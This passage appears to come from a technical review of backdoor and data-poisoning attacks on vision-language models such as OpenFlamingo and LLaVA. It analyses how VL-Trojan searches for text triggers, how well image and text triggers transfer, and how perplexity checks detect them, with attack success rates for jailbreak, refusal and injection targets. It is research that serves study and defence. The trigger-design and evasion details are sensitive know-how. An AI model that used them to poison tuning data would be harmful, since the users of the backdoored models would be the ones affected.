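The encoder in the formula is also a stand-in, because OpenFlamingo's language model processes the instruction directly, without CLIP's text encoder. A low score therefore shows that the string changes the stand-in's vectors, and the attacker has to hope that the victim's language model reacts to it too. It plausibly would, because a meaningless string is unusual in almost any text. But a rare word is unusual as well, and Liang and colleagues don't compare the two, so it is unclear how much the search contributes to the attack on unknown models.

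### The search, round by round

The program encodes the clean instructions and stores their vectors. It then adds each allowed character in turn to all the instructions, encodes them again and computes the score. It keeps only the few characters with the lowest scores.

In the next round, the program extends each kept string by each allowed character, scores the results and again keeps the best few. It repeats this until the strings reach the character budget. It also records the best string so far, whatever its length, and returns that one at the end. A longer string isn't always better, since an extra character can change the tokens in a way that brings the vector back towards the clean one.

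Computer scientists call this method beam search, and the number of strings kept in each round is the beam width. With a width of one, it becomes a greedy search, which keeps only the best character at each step.

An example with invented scores shows why it helps to keep more than one string. Suppose the alphabet contains only a, b and c, and the trigger can have at most two characters. Alone, they score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. The best extension of a scores 0.85, and the best extension of b scores 0.78. A greedy search keeps only a, which has the lowest score, and ends with 0.85. A search that keeps two strings also extends b and finds the string that scores 0.78.

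Keeping two strings offers no guarantee. If the best extension of c scored 0.70, this search would miss it, because it dropped c after the first round. Only a search through every possible string is certain to find the best one, and the cost of that grows very quickly. Take 90 allowed characters, a budget of five and a beam width of three. The first round tests 90 candidates and each of the other four tests at most 3 × 90 = 270, so the total is

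$$90 + 4 \times 270 = 1{,}170$$

There are $90^5$, or about 5.9 billion, strings of exactly five characters. If the encoder could score a thousand candidates a second, an exhaustive search would take 68 days, while the beam search, which scores only 1,170 candidates, would take just over a second. Each candidate requires one encoding per instruction, so with 116 instructions the beam search needs about 136,000 encodings, which is still a small job for a short text encoder.

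In the main text, Liang and colleagues describe strings that grow by one character per round. Their step-by-step listing, however, keeps the scores from all rounds in one list, so the program can retain a high-scoring short string and extend it again. The listing also adds each candidate to the end of the instructions, whereas for the actual poisoning they write that they "randomly interweave" the trigger into the selected instructions. If the position varies, the search score only approximates the string's effect in the poisoned data.

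Zhuang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how much a wider search gains. They minimised the same cosine between a prompt with and without five extra characters, a goal that *CAHS-Attack* (2025) also adopted for attacks on image generators. These are adversarial attacks, not backdoors, but the problem of finding the string is nearly the same. Zhuang and colleagues measured how well the generated pictures still matched the original prompts:

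| Five added characters | Average match of picture and prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| Gradient-guided search | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

Random characters had almost no effect. The genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of strings and mutates them, did much better than the greedy search. This suggests that committing early to one string makes the search less effective. The averages come from only 20 prompts, with ten pictures each, and the standard deviations are as large as 0.042, so the order of the two best methods is uncertain. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test beam search. Each of their strings also had to work for only one prompt, which is easier than finding one string that works for many instructions.

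### Other kinds of text trigger

An attacker doesn't have to search at all. Zhou and colleagues sort the text triggers in earlier research into several types:

| Type | How the attacker marks the text |
|---|---|
| Character | Changes a letter inside a word |
| Word | Inserts a rare or meaningless word |
| Sentence | Adds a fixed, harmless sentence |
| Punctuation | Replaces full stops with exclamation marks, for example |
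| Syntax | Rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure |
| Style | Rewrites the text in a particular style, such as archaic English |
| Semantic | Uses a topic as the trigger, whatever the wording |
| Multi-turn | Spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation |

VL-Trojan builds its trigger from characters, but the trigger most resembles a rare word because it is a separate piece of text that doesn't belong to the sentence.

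An attacker can choose a fixed rare word without a search or an encoder, and users are unlikely to type it by accident. In an ordinary text model, training can also adjust the word's vector until the backdoor works. OpenFlamingo's language model is frozen, so training cannot make this adjustment. A string chosen to change the vectors before any training could then have an advantage over a rare word, if its effect carries over from the stand-in encoder to the language model.

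A fixed sentence reads more naturally, but ordinary users may activate the backdoor by mistake. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews. Their trigger, a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema at the weekend, had an attack success rate of 95.97%. The rate was still 94.41% for a shorter sentence that mentioned only the friends, 92.65% for one that mentioned only the weekend, and 39.59% for one that mentioned only the cinema. None of these sentences exceeded 7% on a clean model. Reviewers often write such sentences, so they would soon notice that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the attacker can reduce these accidental activations by adding correctly labelled training samples that contain parts of the trigger.

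Gradient-guided substitution combines elements of pixel-style optimisation and plain trial and error. The program computes the gradient with respect to the rows of zeros and ones that represent the tokens, but uses it only to shortlist promising replacements. It then runs the model on some or all of the shortlist and keeps the replacement with the best actual score. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on instruction tuning that works this way.

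Substitution needs the shortlist because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many to test at every position, while an alphabet of 90 characters is small enough to search without one. Substitution can also return to any position and change it, whereas VL-Trojan's search never revises a character in the middle of a string it has kept. But the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients that substitution uses. One later method in the survey works without the weights by querying a remote model directly.

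### How visible is the string?

An attacker who allows more characters can reach a lower score, since the program returns the best string found at any length. But each added character makes the string easier to notice, especially in a short question, so Liang and colleagues limit the number of characters. The objective also makes concealment harder, because it rewards strings that make an instruction unlike a normal one.

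A spelling check would probably flag such a string, since it is unlikely to be in a dictionary. But it would also flag surnames, product codes and foreign words, which are common in questions about photographed documents. It would also miss a trigger that turns one real word into another. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the attacker changes "hero" to "her" by removing the last letter.

Perplexity is a more flexible measure. It expresses how surprising a language model finds a text of $m$ words:

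$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\Big)$$

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used it to look for triggers. Their program deletes one word at a time and measures how far the perplexity falls. If the fall exceeds a threshold, the program removes the word for good. They tested this on BERT, a small language model that they had backdoored to misjudge film reviews:

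| Trigger | ASR without the check | ASR with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 38.05% |
| Fairly common word | 99.96% | 32.85% |
| Very common word | 93.30% | 38.57% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 75.60% |

Using common words as triggers offered little protection because the attack inserted them at random places, where they didn't fit. The fixed sentence survived better. Deleting a few of its words may not help much, because fragments worked almost as well as the whole in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

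Short instructions should make the check more sensitive. Yang and colleagues proved a bound for a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. Leaving out a constant close to 1, it is

$$\frac{\text{PPL without } w_j}{\text{PPL with } w_j} \le \big(r \cdot \text{PPL with } w_j\big)^{1/(m-1)}$$

where $r$ is the frequency of the inserted word divided by the frequency of the word pair that it separates. Suppose the pair is 10,000 times as common as the inserted word and the perplexity of the whole text is 100. In a text of six words, removing the insertion must then reduce the perplexity by at least 60%. In a text of 101 words, the bound guarantees a fall of only about 4%. Real checks use stronger language models, but the reason is the same: a single odd word makes up a larger part of a short text.

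False alarms are the main drawback. Qi and colleagues found that their program removed at least one word, usually a rare one, from 28.8% of the clean reviews. If instructions behaved like these reviews, a company that discarded every sample with a suspicious word would remove about 90 of the 116 poisoned samples in the earlier captioning example, but also about 6,600 of the 23,084 clean ones. Deleting only the suspicious words does much less damage. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this reduced accuracy on clean texts by about one percentage point on average.

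*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) tests a simplified perplexity check that removes every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity. The backdoor still had attack success rates of 87.9% and 79.7% on two datasets, and accuracy on clean texts fell by 5.0 and 2.5 points. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), perplexity checks also do poorly against syntactic triggers, which contain no inserted word to delete. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative that alters the input heavily and treats an unchanged output as a sign of a trigger. This method is generally more accurate but takes more computation.

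All of these experiments used text models, most of them classifiers. Liang and colleagues suggest three defences against VL-Trojan, but none checks the instructions for odd strings. A perplexity check would require little extra computation, and it works best on triggers like the searched string. However, it would not detect the image trigger, and an attacker who knows the victim's vision encoder does not need the text trigger.

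## Which part of the trigger does the work when the attacker cannot see the model?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's vision encoder has to design the image trigger on a surrogate encoder, and the trigger often fails on the victim. In VL-Trojan's experiments, adding a text trigger restored the attack almost completely. Later work confirms that attackers need to know little about the victim model to use text triggers. It offers less support for VL-Trojan's search for trigger characters, because a rare word often works as well as a string found by search.

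### Image triggers made on the wrong encoder

OpenFlamingo uses a CLIP encoder called ViT-L/14. Liang and colleagues made triggers on this encoder and on three others from the CLIP family. ViT-B/16 is smaller and ViT-H/14 is larger, but both have the same general design. RN50 is a convolutional network, an older type of image model. They poisoned 0.5% of the data and tuned OpenFlamingo once with the image trigger alone and once with a text trigger added:

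| Encoder used to make the image trigger | ASR on COCO, image trigger only | ASR on COCO, image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

Clean captions scored within three points of the cleanly tuned model's in every run, so the tuning worked. The triggers from ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 did much worse than the unoptimised BadNets patch, which reached 37.30% at the same poisoning rate.

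A rough calculation shows why an optimised trigger can be so specific to one encoder. If $\delta$ is a small change to an image's pixels, the features change by approximately

$$E(I+\delta) - E(I) \approx J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. The search finds a pattern to which the surrogate's $J$ responds strongly. Another encoder has different weights, and may also cut the image into squares of a different size, so its $J$ favours other patterns.

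Suppose the trigger is a 30 × 30 pixel colour patch, which has 2,700 brightness values. If the pattern that most affects the surrogate were unrelated to the one that most affects the victim, the cosine between the two would typically be about $1/\sqrt{2700}$, or 0.02. The surrogate's pattern would then have only 2% of the effect of an equally strong pattern made for the victim, measured along the direction to which the victim is most sensitive.

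Real encoders have something in common because they learn similar tasks from similar images, and the RN50 trigger did transfer to some extent. Oddly, the best surrogate was the one whose design least resembles the victim's. Liang and colleagues don't explain this, and they report only one result per surrogate. In their plots of the victim's features, images poisoned with the surrogate triggers were poorly separated from clean ones, which fits the low success rates of the two transformer surrogates.

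The success rates probably exaggerate the differences between the triggers. The BadNets patch became almost useless with half as many poisoned samples, so near this poisoning rate a modest change can determine whether the model learns the backdoor. The RN50 trigger may therefore have moved the features much less than sixty times as far as the ViT-B/16 trigger did.

### What the text trigger's success leaves open

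Liang and colleagues conclude that the text trigger depends less on knowledge of the victim model. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show that the character search was necessary. Even the run with the correct vision encoder used a text trigger designed on a stand-in text encoder. All four strings worked, which we would also expect if almost any odd string were enough.

Measuring how much the search helps would require another run with the same image trigger and poisoning rate but an unsearched string of equal length. The 2024 preprint has no such run. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Liang and colleagues again credit the search with better black-box performance but mention no such comparison.

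The preprint tests the searched string without an image trigger only at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, where the string's ASR was 0.96% on COCO and 0.10% on Flickr-30K. At the same rate, adding the string to an image trigger made on the correct encoder raised the ASR on COCO only from 96.68% to 97.86%.

Liang and colleagues infer that the text trigger needs a higher poisoning rate. If so, the string became effective somewhere between 58 and 116 poisoned samples. Alternatively, weak image and text triggers may have combined into a signal strong enough to learn. The preprint doesn't include a run with text alone at 0.5%, which would help to separate these explanations. The near-perfect results with two almost useless image triggers make it more likely that the text was mainly responsible for the attack's success.

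### Searched and unsearched strings on OpenFlamingo

A research group that overlaps with VL-Trojan's later ran a closer comparison. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, also tuned only OpenFlamingo's connector, on the same image-description dataset, and tested it on COCO. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, their text triggers had these success rates:

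| Text trigger | Length in characters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsearched string | 6 | 4.78% |
| Unsearched string | 12 | 54.38% |
| Fixed sentence | 12 | 51.28% |
| String found by gradient-guided substitution | 6 | over 99% |

At six characters, changing the string turned an attack that almost always failed into one that almost always worked. This is good evidence that the choice of string matters when the language model is frozen. But it doesn't fully supply the missing control, because a black-box attacker can't use gradient-guided substitution, and VL-Trojan's search optimises a different score.

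The searched string may also have worked because it contained special characters, which the researchers point out are very rare in the training data and may therefore stand out. If so, an attacker could choose unusual symbols by hand.

The same paper introduces a similar attack called MABA, which puts fixed symbols in the text and coloured patches in the image. It decides where to put them using an attribution method, which estimates which parts of an input matter most. MABA's attack success rate was over 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. It didn't require searching for the symbols one character at a time, but the image patches may also have contributed to its success.

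### Plain words when the language model can learn

*BackdoorVLM* tests VL-Trojan alongside simpler attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the main experiments, the researchers trained both the connector and the language model. They added about 200 poisoned samples to 20,000 clean ones (captions, questions with answers, and longer dialogues), a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. They compared three text triggers, five image triggers and four combinations of text and image.

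The five targets differ in difficulty. For targeted refusal, the model has to produce a fixed sentence word for word, and for malicious injection it has to end its answer with a fixed phrase. A jailbreak counted as successful if the response began with a fixed phrase of compliance, which is a fairly lenient test because it ignores what comes after. In the perceptual hijack, the model had to answer as though it had been shown the Mona Lisa. In concept substitution, it had to write "banana" instead of "car".

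The table gives the ASR for LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen2.5-VL second:

| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Small image patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
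| Blended picture | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Rare word and patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |
| VL-Trojan | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 68.3 / 55.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |

A single rare word, chosen without any search, succeeded almost every time on four of the five targets, which left VL-Trojan little room to improve. On the fifth, concept substitution, the rare word succeeded less often but still did better than VL-Trojan on both models.

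This doesn't prove that the rare word is the better trigger. Adding a plain patch to it raised the ASR for concept substitution slightly on LLaVA-1.5 but lowered it from 77.5% to 38.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Given swings that large, a 5-point gap on one model means little. Among the two-part triggers, the rare word and patch did better than VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 but worse on Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that when the language model is trainable, an attacker doesn't need the character search to get a reliable text trigger.

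The models' ordinary performance also fell only slightly, with accuracy on questions about images dropping from 76.7 to about 75.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.1 to about 81.7 for Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell by the same amount in runs where the backdoor failed, so the loss probably came from the additional tuning.

### Testing the two halves separately

The researchers also tested the models poisoned with VL-Trojan using only half of the trigger. For refusal, the text half had an ASR of 100.0% on both models and the image half had 0.0%. The pattern was much the same for the other targets, again with LLaVA-1.5 first:

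| Target | Text half only | Image half only | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious injection | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| Jailbreak | 99.9 / 98.9 | 0.0 / 2.9 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| Concept substitution | 66.2 / 51.4 | 0.0 / 3.2 | 68.3 / 55.9 |
| Perceptual hijack | 96.8 / 95.0 | 0.1 / 3.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |

Every poisoned sample in training contained both VL-Trojan's image trigger and its text trigger, so the model could learn the backdoor from the text and largely ignore the image. The image trigger might still work on these models if the poisoned samples contained only that trigger, but this was not tested.

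The linear readout from the discussion of frozen encoders illustrates how this happens. Each training step widens the gap between the scores of triggered and clean inputs in proportion to the squared distance that the trigger moves the features. With two triggers, the gap grows by

$$\eta\,\big(\lVert \Delta_{\text{text}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{image}} \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{image}}$ are the two changes in the features. If the text trigger moves its features three times as far as the image trigger does, the text accounts for nine tenths of the gap. Suppose the model switches to the target response halfway across. The text half then always works by itself and the image half never does, although the model has learned something about both.

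Once the gap is wide enough, the loss on the poisoned samples is close to zero, so training does little to strengthen the response to the image. The benchmark's longer runs fit this explanation. With the rare word and patch as the trigger, the ASR was close to 100% for almost all targets after one pass over the data, but the image half alone still had an ASR near zero after four more passes.

The image half mattered much more when the researchers prevented the model from relying on text. For each poisoned sample, they added a copy with only the text trigger and another with only the image trigger, both with the normal response. The model now had to detect both halves to keep the loss low. On LLaVA-1.5, this gave the following results:

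| Target and trigger | Text half only | Image half only | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, rare word and patch | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Refusal, VL-Trojan | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Jailbreak, rare word and patch | 19.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Jailbreak, VL-Trojan | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Perceptual hijack, rare word and patch | 45.9% | 0.1% | 49.6% |
| Perceptual hijack, VL-Trojan | 26.8% | 0.3% | 77.8% |

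*BackdoorVLM* treats these runs as further evidence that text dominates, because the text half of the trigger still activates the backdoor more often than the image half. Comparing the text half with the full trigger is more informative. With VL-Trojan, adding the image half raised the refusal rate from 9.3% to 98.8%, so LLaVA-1.5 must have learned to detect the image trigger. With the plain patch, adding it made almost no difference.

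Optimisation may have made VL-Trojan's patch easier to detect, but so may its position, because the researchers always put it in the same corner and placed the plain patch at random. They also write that the optimisation minimises the distance between poisoned and clean features, whereas VL-Trojan's separation loss does the opposite. This is probably a slip in the wording. On Qwen2.5-VL, even the plain patch became useful under this training, with a refusal rate of 9.8% for the word alone and 93.6% for the word and patch together.

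### Image triggers that need no surrogate

A black-box attacker can also use an image trigger that isn't designed for any particular encoder. The best example is the blended picture, which succeeded between 70.2% and 97.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of about 1%. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-VL, where its success rate ranged from 29.9% to 72.2%.

The small patch failed on both models, and some of its success rates overstate its effect. LLaVA-1.5 made the concept substitution 17.1% of the time with the patch, but also 11.2% of the time without it.

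*BackdoorVLM* attributes the advantage of the blended picture to its size. If the image isn't resized afterwards, a 30 × 30 pixel patch usually touches about nine of the encoder's 576 squares, while the blended picture changes all of them. The encoder's attention maps also showed a concentrated response to the patch and a more diffuse one to the blended picture. The researchers suggest that the model may need to detect only part of the blended picture to activate the backdoor.

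At a poisoning rate of about 5%, the patch and the SIG wave pattern caught up on LLaVA-1.5 for refusals and the other four targets. On those four, the success rates of these two triggers and the blended picture ranged from 65.4% to 99.8%. SIG's 66.1% for jailbreaks includes some ordinary compliance, since the rate was 16.3% without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't report the same comparison for Qwen2.5-VL.

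The researchers then varied which parts of LLaVA-1.5 they trained, using the patch at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Target | Encoder only | Language model only | Language model and connector, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Malicious injection | 86.8% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Jailbreak | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| Concept substitution | 41.4% | 64.0% | 82.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | 85.6% | 45.7% | 93.6% |

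The patch could cause refusals whichever of these parts was trainable. Training the encoder helped more with the perceptual hijack, which changes what the model appears to see, and training the language model helped more with substituting one word for another. LoRA trains only small added matrices, but it offered no protection, which matters for someone adapting a model on a small budget.

### Text also dominates in an image editor

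Text triggers can overwhelm image triggers in other kinds of model too. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, planted backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture following a written instruction. The backdoor's target output was a fixed picture. They scored each output by its cosine similarity to the target picture minus its similarity to the correct edit.

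They divided the credit between the triggers with Shapley values, a method from game theory. If $v$ is the score, the image trigger's share is

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})\big]$$

The image trigger's share is the average of its effect alone and its effect when the text trigger is already present. The tests covered three pairs of text and image triggers at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The text trigger's share was between 0.74 and 1.00 in every run. The image trigger's share was between 0.09 and 0.14 for glasses, and no more than 0.034 for a white box or a stop sign.

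Wang and colleagues also measured the interaction between the triggers, which is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects. It was negative in every run, which they take as a sign of redundancy or interference. In one run with the glasses at 5%, where every poisoned sample contained both triggers, the image trigger's share was 0.1063 and the interaction was −0.2185. Together, these values imply that the glasses raised the score by 0.216 on their own but lowered it by only 0.003 when the text trigger was present. This looks like redundancy, because the text trigger had already produced the target picture.

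In other runs, each poisoned sample had a trigger in either the text or the image, so the model couldn't use a text trigger to learn the samples that had only an image trigger. The white box and the stop sign still contributed almost nothing, which suggests that they were weak triggers in themselves. Diffusion models work very differently from multimodal language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about LLaVA or OpenFlamingo.

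### Why the results differ between models

On OpenFlamingo, a short unsearched string did worse than a plain image patch. On LLaVA-1.5, the order was reversed:

| | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parts | connector | connector and language model |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | about 1% |
| Target | banana caption | fixed refusal |
| Plain image patch | 37.30% | 0.0% |
| Unsearched text | 4.78% with 6 characters, 54.38% with 12 | 100.0% with one rare word |

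The higher poisoning rate can't easily explain the reversal, because more poisoned samples should help both kinds of trigger. The rare word more likely succeeds because the language model is trainable, so training can adapt it to the word. OpenFlamingo's language model is frozen, so the string has to stand out to it already.

The comparison is also limited because the patches weren't identical and a refusal may be easier or harder to learn than a caption about a banana. None of these studies trains the same model on the same trigger word twice, once with the language model frozen and once with it trainable. *BackdoorVLM*'s comparison of trained parts comes closest, but it uses only an image patch and has no run that trains only the connector.

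If this explanation is right, an attacker whose victim keeps the language model frozen needs a distinctive string, though perhaps not one found by search. A natural-sounding sentence would be enough for most targets if the victim trains the language model.

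## Do the attacks carry over to other models, data and targets?

An attacker who poisons a dataset can't choose which model a victim will tune on it, or what users will later ask or show that model. VL-Trojan kept working on a new task and on larger models in the same family. Tests by other researchers gave less consistent results, especially on Qwen2.5-VL and when the attacker planted several triggers at once.

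### Tuned on one task, triggered on another

Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo on pairs of similar images, with instructions to find the differences. They poisoned 116 pairs, using a target response which stated that one image showed a banana and the other didn't. They then asked the model to caption single photographs from COCO:

| Attack | ASR after tuning on image descriptions | ASR after tuning on differences |
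|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.30% | 26.80% |
| Blended | 30.72% | 37.18% |
| ISSBA | 10.36% | 2.08% |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 1.42% |
| SIG | 0.88% | 2.32% |
| VL-Trojan | 99.82% | 99.98% |

Changing the task didn't weaken VL-Trojan at all. Liang and colleagues conclude that users can't escape a backdoor simply by giving instructions that differ from those in the tuning data. However, the attack prompts kept the conversational layout of the tuning data, and VL-Trojan's prompts also contained its text trigger.

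With 116 poisoned samples, BadNets succeeded 26.80% of the time on the dataset of differences, although they made up only 0.16% of its roughly 72,500 samples. On the image descriptions, it succeeded only 0.66% of the time with 58 poisoned samples, which made up a larger share, 0.25%. The number of poisoned samples may therefore matter more than their share, since the model sees each one once per pass over the data, however many clean samples there are. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to rely on clean data to weaken the attack.

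### Larger models and longer responses

OpenFlamingo comes in versions with three, four and nine billion parameters. They differ mainly in their language model and share a vision encoder, so an image trigger made for one can be used on the others. VL-Trojan's attack success rate was high on all three.

Most attacks worked better on the largest version than on the smallest, so Liang and colleagues infer that larger models are more vulnerable. This is weak evidence, because the smallest version, unlike the largest, has an instruction-tuned language model. BadNets and some other attacks also worked better on the four-billion-parameter version, whose language model comes from a different family, than on the nine-billion-parameter one.

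To test other targets, Liang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.1%, or about 23 samples, and replaced "banana" with "turtle", "tiger", "telephone", "chair" or "bicycle". The ASR varied with the word. They also lengthened the response in steps from "banana" to "delicious ripe banana on the table", and the ASR tended to fall as the response got longer.

A longer response gives the model more chances to deviate from the target. Suppose it writes each word of the target correctly 95% of the time when all the previous words are correct. A response that begins with "banana" then succeeds 95% of the time. If "banana" is the third word, as in the longest response, the rate is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. The wording changed along with the length, so it may explain some of the decline. Length also seems to matter less with more poisoned samples. The eight-word banana sentence in the main experiments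 succeeded more than 99% of the time with 116 poisoned samples.

### The smaller lead in the journal version

VL-Trojan's reported lead over older attacks shrank from 62.52 percentage points in the preprint to 15.68 in the journal version. In the journal abstract, Liang and colleagues don't name the baseline, dataset or poisoning rate behind the new figure, so the cause of the change is unknown.

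A different baseline could explain it, as could averaging over several datasets or models. The poisoning rate alone can also change VL-Trojan's lead substantially. In the preprint, VL-Trojan led BadNets by 62.52 points at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and by 97.20 points at 0.25%. At 10%, Liang and colleagues found in their study of domain shift that all six image attacks they tested on OpenFlamingo had an ASR above 76%, which leaves little room for a large lead.

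In the journal abstract, Liang and colleagues also replaced "isolating and clustering" with the broader "active reshaping of poisoned features", but the new wording doesn't establish that the method changed. They also added "architectures" to the conditions under which the attack is robust, without naming any.

### When the tuning data looks different from the user's

In the domain-shift study, Liang and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker builds poisoned samples from data that doesn't resemble what users later show the model. They made six altered versions of an image-description dataset, using an image generator to redraw the pictures in an Expressionist or a realistic style, and language models to shorten or expand the questions or the answers. They then tuned OpenFlamingo on each version, with 5% of the samples poisoned, and tested it on ordinary photographs and questions.

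Their measure of generalisation, ASR-G, compares the result with an attack on the unaltered dataset. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{ASR after tuning on altered data}}{\text{ASR after tuning on original data}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the attack lost nothing. The ratio can flatter a weak attack: one that succeeded 4% of the time in both cases would also score 1. The success rates themselves are more informative. For the redrawn pictures, they were as follows on COCO:

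| Attack | How it marks the image | Expressionist pictures | Realistic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Mixes in a second picture | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| DualKey | Optimised patch, with a text trigger | 97.36% | 39.94% |
| LowFrequency | Changes frequency components | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| InputAware | Generates a pattern for each image | 32.70% | 7.50% |
| BadNets | Adds a fixed patch | 7.68% | 14.32% |
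| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 0.84% | 0.86% |

Blended lost little of its effectiveness, while BadNets almost stopped working. But the BadNets patch regained a high ASR when the researchers mixed in some of the original dataset, even with 90% redrawn pictures and 10% original ones. Most victims probably tune on a mixture of sources, so the failure with redrawn pictures alone may have little relevance to them.

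Among the text triggers, strings with special characters carried over best to reworded questions, and triggers that rewrite the question in a particular style did worst. Most attacks became more successful when the answers were altered. This is less surprising given that only the clean answers needed to change, while the banana response could stay the same.

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers generalise better if they have distinctive patterns and don't depend on a particular model or dataset. Their results support distinctiveness better than independence. The special-character strings generalised well even though they came from gradient-guided substitution, which depends on a model's weights, whereas the BadNets patch, which depends on neither model nor data, generalised badly. Liang and colleagues also suggest that a trigger competes with the ordinary content of an image, so an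 attack carries over better if the model relies less on that content. VL-Trojan wasn't among the ten attacks in the study. DualKey, the closest to it in design, generalised fully from one style but lost about half its success with the other.

MABA, the attack that the researchers built on these conclusions, had a reported mean ASR-G of 0.682 across OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2, compared with 0.318 for BadNets. (The six values listed for each attack average 0.61 for MABA and 0.27 for BadNets, but the gain is nearly the same.) Blended scored higher, at 0.986, but it alters the whole image and is harder to hide.

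MABA carried over poorly to BLIP-2, where it scored 0.21 and 0.26, compared with 0.77 or more on the other two models. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because tuning changes fewer of BLIP-2's parameters.

Liang and colleagues report an ASR of up to 97% for all the attacks they compared at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, so MABA's high ASR at that rate isn't an advantage over older attacks. The tuning set in that test had 350,000 samples, so 700 were poisoned, six times as many as in VL-Trojan's main experiments. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, simple triggers should do well in a dataset of that size.

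### Several triggers in one model

An attacker may want several triggers, each with its own target response. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on three models by planting one, two or four image triggers in a single round of tuning. In the main test, each trigger was meant to make the model describe the picture as showing a different public figure.

Alongside the ASR, they measured how often the model gave one of the attacker's responses but chose the wrong one, which they call the target confusion rate. VL-Trojan's results were as follows, with the ASR first and the confusion rate second:

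| Model and test photographs | One trigger (ASR only) | Two triggers | Four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, Flickr-30K | 94.40% | 92.50% / 5.45% | 75.83% / 22.50% |
| MiniGPT-v2, COCO | 98.60% | 94.95% / 2.15% | 97.73% / 1.83% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr-30K | 99.90% | 94.80% / 5.05% | 92.18% / 7.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 98.80% | 98.60% / 1.15% | 92.38% / 7.43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Flickr-30K | 4.00% | 49.95% / 38.95% | 40.75% / 46.20% |
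| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | 99.50% | 57.50% / 18.40% | 0.05% / 70.08% |

Nothing in VL-Trojan's losses keeps images with different triggers apart, which helps to explain the confusion. If $k$ triggers produce the same features, the model can't tell which response belongs to which. Even if it always gives one of the attacker's responses, on average it can only achieve

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{confusion rate} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

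With four triggers, that means 25% and 75%. The SIG wave pattern came close to these values on LLaVA-1.5, with 27.93% and 69.43% on Flickr-30K, although a single SIG trigger had succeeded 93.00% of the time. VL-Trojan did far better on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, so its triggers must have produced considerably different features.

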